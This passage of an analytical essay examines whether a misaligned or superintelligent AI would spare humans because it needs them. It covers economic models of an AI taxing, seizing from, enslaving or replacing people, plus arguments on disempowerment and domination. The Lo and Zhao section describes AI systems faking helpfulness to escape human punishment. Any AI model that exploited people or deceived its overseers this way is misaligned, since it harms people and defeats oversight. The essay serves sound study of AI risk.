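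The number of robots could grow quickly, however. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) explain that factories have always needed more workers as they added machines, so a shortage of people eventually limited growth. Once robots can do nearly all skilled work, they can build more robots, factories and power plants, and the industrial base can double many times without human labour. Until then, AIs might direct people to do the physical work, but the rewards for automating it would be enormous, partly because skilled workers such as electricians would be highly paid.

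People supply money as well as labour, because companies build data centres partly with savings from wages. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* models the point at which automation earns enough to pay for its own expansion. After that point, AI could do without those savings too.

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty, and his middle guess is fifty years. They disagree mostly about robots. Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots mainly lack good enough brains, which AI companies are improving fast. Lee thinks the robots' bodies, particularly their hands, are also a long way behind, and that the robots break down too often. He remembers delivery robots that seemed to work very well six years ago and still aren't everywhere.

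Being needed could stop protecting most people well before AIs become fully self-sufficient. Cotra stresses that it matters whether AIs need a million people or a thousand, because a small group could be made up of volunteers or people under threat. An AI that needed ten thousand technicians would have a reason to keep them healthy, but not the other eight billion people.

### Why a tyrant might hold back

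Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, makes the best case that need would protect people. He models a misaligned AI, which he defines as one that gives no weight to human welfare. The AI needs zinc to make paperclips, and humans own the zinc. Even this AI will buy the zinc rather than steal it, as long as a government can punish theft and finds it worthwhile to do so. Thompson then removes humanity's defences from the model one at a time.

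Suppose the AI is too strong for any government to punish, but equally strong AIs control the neighbouring territories. People can move some of their production to a rival. An AI that takes everything will drive them out, so each AI does better to take a little less and keep them. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". Serfs in western Europe who could leave for the towns were in a similar position. Thompson acknowledges that this protection fails if the AIs collude or one defeats the rest.

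Even people with nowhere to go may have some protection if their ruler has what the economist Mancur Olson called an *encompassing interest*, a stake in the long-run output of the people it takes from. A ruler who plans to come back next year leaves villagers enough to keep working, while a robber passing through takes everything.

Thompson expresses this as a choice between taxing people every year and seizing everything at once. Let *T* be the yearly tax, *S* what the AI gets in the year it seizes everything, and *s* the smaller amount it can take in each later year, when people have little reason to produce. The AI's patience is *d*, a number between 0 and 1. If *d* is 0.9, a tonne of zinc next year is worth 0.9 tonnes now. The total value of each policy is:

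- Taxing: *T* + *dT* + *d*²*T* + … = *T*/(1 − *d*)
- Seizing: *S* + *ds* + *d*²*s* + … = *S* + *ds*/(1 − *d*)

Taxing is at least as good when:

*T*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *S* + *ds*/(1 − *d*)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives *T* ≥ *S* − *dS* + *ds*, which rearranges to:

*d*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

The right-hand side is what the AI gains this year by seizing instead of taxing. The left-hand side is the output that seizure destroys, discounted because the loss comes later.

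Thompson gives no numbers, so suppose that *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10. The condition becomes 90*d* ≥ 60, and the AI taxes if its patience, *d*, is at least 0.67. If *d* is 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and seizing 190. If *d* is 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and seizing 110, so the AI seizes everything.

He expects a powerful AI to be patient because it has backups and no natural lifespan. He warns that training AIs to care only about the short term, as some safety researchers suggest, could make a powerful one more destructive. But a potentially long life isn't enough to make an AI patient. If it expected its developer to replace it next year, or a rival to overrun it, it would have a reason to grab what it could. Likewise, Caribbean planters who expected slavery to end had less reason to protect their workers' long-term health.

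A patient AI might even limit its own power. Thompson points out that rulers have sometimes promised fixed taxes or fair procedures so that their subjects would invest more. An AI could do the same if it valued the extra zinc more than the freedom it gave up. This would make people safer, but only while the AI benefited from it.

### Refusing to produce

In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future income to protect. People can still refuse to produce more than they need to live on. The AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined, so if it wants more, it has to pay in advance. Thompson adapts this idea from Peter Leeson's model of banditry in late precolonial west central Africa.

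Suppose the zinc is worth 50 to the AI when it arrives, after subtracting the payment, and the AI could get 30 by ignoring humans and doing something else. It will pay in advance if the later 50 is worth at least 30 to it now, which requires a patience of at least 0.6.

This threat works only if the AI can't force people to work. Enslaved people also controlled work they had not yet done, and owners used whips to make them do it. Fenoaltea's distinction between effort and care suggests that force would work least well on delicate tasks, such as adjusting a chip-making machine. AI companies could also earn a great deal by replacing the people who do those tasks.

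Thompson considers an AI that enslaves humans and concludes that the same incentives apply. A patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education when these raised the long-run value of what it extracted, and would avoid torture that reduced output. He argues that self-interest therefore protects the enslaved from "gratuitous cruelty".

The word "gratuitous" greatly limits this promise. Much of the cruelty of slavery was profitable, including whippings meant to frighten everyone who saw them. Thompson's condition includes only the AI's income, much as the egg barn's profit formula left out the hens' welfare. This AI would be indifferent between two ways of getting 40 a year, even if people were content under one and miserable under the other.

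### Adding the option to replace humans

Thompson's AI can trade with people, tax them, steal from them or ignore them, but it can't replace them with machines. He argues in a footnote that it would value human output because of comparative advantage, since its own computing power would be better used for hard engineering than for producing zinc. But an AI could build simpler machines to mine zinc and keep its best chips for engineering, just as a farmer can buy a tractor to free up his own time.

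To see what this option changes, keep the same numbers and suppose that people produce 100 a year. The AI can now seize that 100, spend 400 on putting machines where the people were, and collect *R* a year from the machines after paying for their upkeep, starting next year. This is worth:

100 − 400 + *dR*/(1 − *d*)

The last column of the table shows how much the machines must yield each year before replacing people becomes the AI's best choice.

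| Patience (*d*) | Value of taxing | Value of seizing | Yearly yield that makes replacement best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 110 | More than 410 |
| 0.7 | 133 | 123 | More than 186 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 190 | More than 78 |
| 0.99 | 4,000 | 1,090 | More than 43 |

In Thompson's model, patience protects humans because it makes the AI value their future output. Once machines can replace people, patience also makes the AI more willing to buy machines that take years to pay for themselves. A very patient AI would replace people with machines that produced less than half as much, because it has to leave people 60 of every 100 units they produce so that they keep working, but can keep everything the machines produce beyond their upkeep.

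This calculation assumes that the machines and the people can't both stay. With enough room and energy, the AI could run its machines and still tax the people. It would have a reason to remove them only when they took up something it could use better, as horses did when farmers found more profitable uses for the land that fed them. The conversion might also fail, or people might resist it, which would raise the cost above 400.

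Replacing humans with machines also weakens humanity's other defences. Rival AIs compete for refugees only while a refugee produces more than it takes to keep him. Refusing to produce becomes less effective as the AI's alternatives improve. If machines raised the value of ignoring humans from 30 to 45, the AI would compensate them in advance only if its patience were at least 0.9, and at 55 no level of patience would be enough.

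Thompson discusses a self-sufficient AI in his conclusion. He thinks it would have little reason to steal, but might cause great harm as a by-product, for example through pollution. He suggests that humans could bribe it to stop, and that the greater the harm, the harder they would try to find the money. But a strong incentive to pay wouldn't give humans the means to do so, just as it didn't for horses sent to be slaughtered for pet food. An AI that needs nothing from humans may want nothing they can offer.

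### What if AIs don't calculate?

Lo and Zhao examine Butler's hope without assuming that AIs plan or bargain. In their model, the kinds of AI that make more copies of themselves become more common, as in natural selection. Each copy either helps humans, which slows its own spread, or uses all its resources to make more copies. In ordinary times, the helpful copies become a smaller share of the total.

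Occasionally a failure hits every copy in a family of AIs at once, perhaps because they share a flaw or a power supply. Humans can then restore some of them. If people mostly restore the helpful ones, a family that gives some help is more likely to recover, and over many generations it can outgrow a family that never helps.

Helpful AIs gain an advantage from this insurance only if humans choose carefully which systems to restore. If humans restore helpful and unhelpful systems alike, the helpers give something up and get nothing extra in return. Their help may make humanity richer and better at repairs, but the selfish families benefit just as much. In this model, then, needing humans is not enough to make AIs helpful.

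When humans offer nothing except restoration, the share of AI activity that selection leaves helpful is:

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *a* + *h*)/(2*a* − 1)

Here *p* is the chance of a shared failure in each generation of AI, and *c* is the share of its resources that a copy gives up by helping. Humans restore a helpful copy with probability *a*, their accuracy, and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *a*. *h* is the AIs' ability to restore themselves, as a fraction of humans' ability to restore them. The formula applies when *a* is above one half, and a negative result means no helping survives.

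The table uses a failure chance of 2 per cent and a cost of helping of 10 per cent, values that Lo and Zhao also use.

| Humans' accuracy | AIs' own repair ability, relative to humans' | Share of activity that is helpful |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 85% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 100% | 25% | 0 |

Even with perfect judgement, only a fifth of AI activity is helpful to humans, because failures are rare and helping takes a lot of resources. That share falls to zero once AIs are about a fifth as capable as humans of restoring failed AIs, long before they are self-sufficient.

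AIs may give humans some help but not enough for them to survive. In one set of simulations, Lo and Zhao choose values for which humans survive as AIs multiply only if more than 32 per cent of AI activity is helpful. If AIs could grow without human support and only 10 per cent of their activity was helpful, the human population would shrink to nothing even as AIs continued to provide some services.

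Complete dependence protects humans in a different way. If AIs can't restore themselves at all, a shrinking human population can repair fewer of them, so the number of AIs falls as more of them fail, and humans recover. The AIs therefore can't drive humanity to extinction, however little they help people. This protects the species, but a great many people could die before the recovery began.

Such dependence may not last. An AI family can put resources into helping humans or into repairing itself, and selection favours whichever restores it more. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, the families that do best give up helping completely as soon as self-repair becomes slightly more effective. Growth in the number of AIs can have the same effect, because they share a limited amount of human help and each eventually gets very little.

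Humans may also stop checking which AIs are helpful, because checking takes effort and people who don't check can still get most of the benefits. If everyone shares those benefits equally, selection among humans removes the people who check.

Governments and companies could punish unhelpful AIs by limiting how many copies run, but harsher punishment isn't always better. In Lo and Zhao's example, humans misjudge one AI in ten, and the punishment works only if it cuts the number of copies by between about 12 and 56 per cent. If the cut is smaller, an AI still does better by being selfish. If it is larger, an AI does better by faking helpfulness, because honest systems are sometimes punished by mistake and convincing fakes never are.

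The outcome can also depend on luck. Lo and Zhao ran one version of the model 1,000 times from the same starting point, with AIs that could partly restore themselves. Humans reached lasting growth within ten human generations in 52 per cent of the runs. Early failures among the AIs helped, because they gave people time to build their ability to repair and reward helpful systems.

Lo and Zhao describe their results as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts, because nobody can yet measure most of these quantities. An AI that could plan might also behave quite differently, helping humans until it had built its own repair system, even if no shared failure had ever occurred.

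### Are humans the best way to do anything?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. On the book's website, they reject the idea that usefulness could save us. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, they imagine an AI that loves symmetry. Humans are fairly symmetrical and make symmetrical things, such as car wheels, but the AI wouldn't need to keep them for that, because it could make far more symmetrical things by using the same matter differently.

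Even if the AI wanted human symmetry in particular, it could clone the most symmetrical person and store the copies using as few resources as possible, instead of keeping the people who are alive now. Yudkowsky and Soares think the same reasoning defeats hopes that an AI would preserve people because it valued truth, curiosity or art. They expect that an AI that wanted only the things people produce would find a better source or treat people as farmers treat hens.

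The treatment of farm animals supports much of this. Farmers bred chickens for growth and crowded laying hens because it was profitable. Yudkowsky and Soares write that some modern chickens have such huge breasts that they can't walk, which is true of a small minority. They also argue that pressure for better treatment had to come from people who cared about chickens directly. Cage bans fit this argument, since campaigners pushed for them and producers mostly resisted.

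*Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, another page on the site, applies the argument to human intelligence. A human and an AI playing chess together beat a human alone but lose to an AI alone. Doctors who combine their judgement with an AI's diagnosis often do worse than the AI by itself. Some people think humans would still be useful for their different points of view, but Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence could design AI minds far more varied than human ones.

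They describe an AI that has become very good at making things. Before it reaches that stage, humans might be the best available solution to many problems, as they now are in chip factories. On Lee's forecast, that period could last decades. People could use the time to build protections that don't depend on usefulness, but the AI would also have time to develop substitutes.

### Did horses die out as they describe?

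In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer people who take comfort in the horses that survived. They write that the number of horses fell by more than 80 per cent after peaking around 1910, in a "catastrophic collapse in population and massive upsurge in death". They say the remaining horses are there because people like them.

The number of horses and mules on American farms did fall by almost 90 per cent between 1918 and 1960, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that deaths surged at the start of the decline. Farmers mainly bred fewer colts, and large-scale slaughter seems to have come only decades after their numbers peaked.

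If humans declined as horses did, most people now alive could live out their lives while fewer and fewer children were born. That would still be a terrible loss, but not a massacre. Horses declined slowly only because tractors replaced them slowly. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to find substitutes much faster, so the slow decline of horses doesn't refute their forecast. But they can't use the horse as an example of mass killing soon after a substitute appeared.

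They are mostly right about the survivors, since Americans now keep most of their horses for pleasure or sport. But people can like riding without caring about a particular horse. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even more horses would have gone if people could have bought artificial ones that were cheaper and more fun to ride. An owner who loved the horse itself would still have kept it. They conclude that an AI would have to care about humans themselves, and they think companies racing to build a superintelligence are unlikely to give it even a little of this concern.

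### States and firms that stop needing people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people might lose their protection before any AI took power, because human institutions would stop needing them. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't work without human participation. As AI takes over more of the work and the decisions, both reasons could weaken, even if no single AI tries to seize control.

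Olson's idea of an encompassing interest was about human rulers, so Thompson's condition can apply to them too. A government funded by income tax has a reason to want healthy, educated workers. If most of its revenue came from a few AI companies, it would lose much less when people were ill or badly taught. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but a ruler with an automated army wouldn't need their consent. Employees can strike, resign or report a crime, and a firm without employees faces none of these risks.

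Governments also look after people they don't need as taxpayers or soldiers. Most democracies pay pensions to retired people, who vote and have relatives who care about them. Norway remained a democracy while earning a great deal from oil, so a state doesn't have to abandon its citizens when it finds another source of money. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, and it still needs people to run them. Voters might be able to keep control of an automated state if they secured that control while officials and soldiers were still human.

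### Is a kind master good enough?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that even a superintelligence that cares about people would be a disaster for human freedom. He begins with a remark that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made in 1970: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow thinks we shouldn't want to be pets, even with a very kind owner.

His argument draws on Philip Pettit's account of freedom. According to Pettit, one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will, without having to consider their interests, even if it never interferes. A dog with the run of the house is still unfree, because its owner can shut it in the kitchen whenever he likes. Citizens can be free under a government only because they can challenge its decisions and, in the end, remove it, but nobody could remove a superintelligence.

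The treatise in Butler's *Erewhon* also rejects comfortable servitude, but mostly because of the lost rank. Sparrow's objection also concerns practical consequences. People living at an AI's mercy would have a reason to flatter it and avoid annoying it, and would find it hard to plan their lives. Frederick Douglass had a fairly good arrangement with Hugh Auld, who ended it when Douglass came back late from a weekend away.

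Some people would gladly accept this loss of freedom if the AI ended disease and poverty. Others might say that an AI that could never want to harm them would hardly be their master. Sparrow admits that such a case tests the limits of the usual ideas about freedom. He still thinks people would be unfree if only the AI's wishes protected them from harm, and he doubts that anyone could make a superintelligence's wishes permanent. He allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, but he concludes that we have strong reason to stop research that could lead to a superintelligence.
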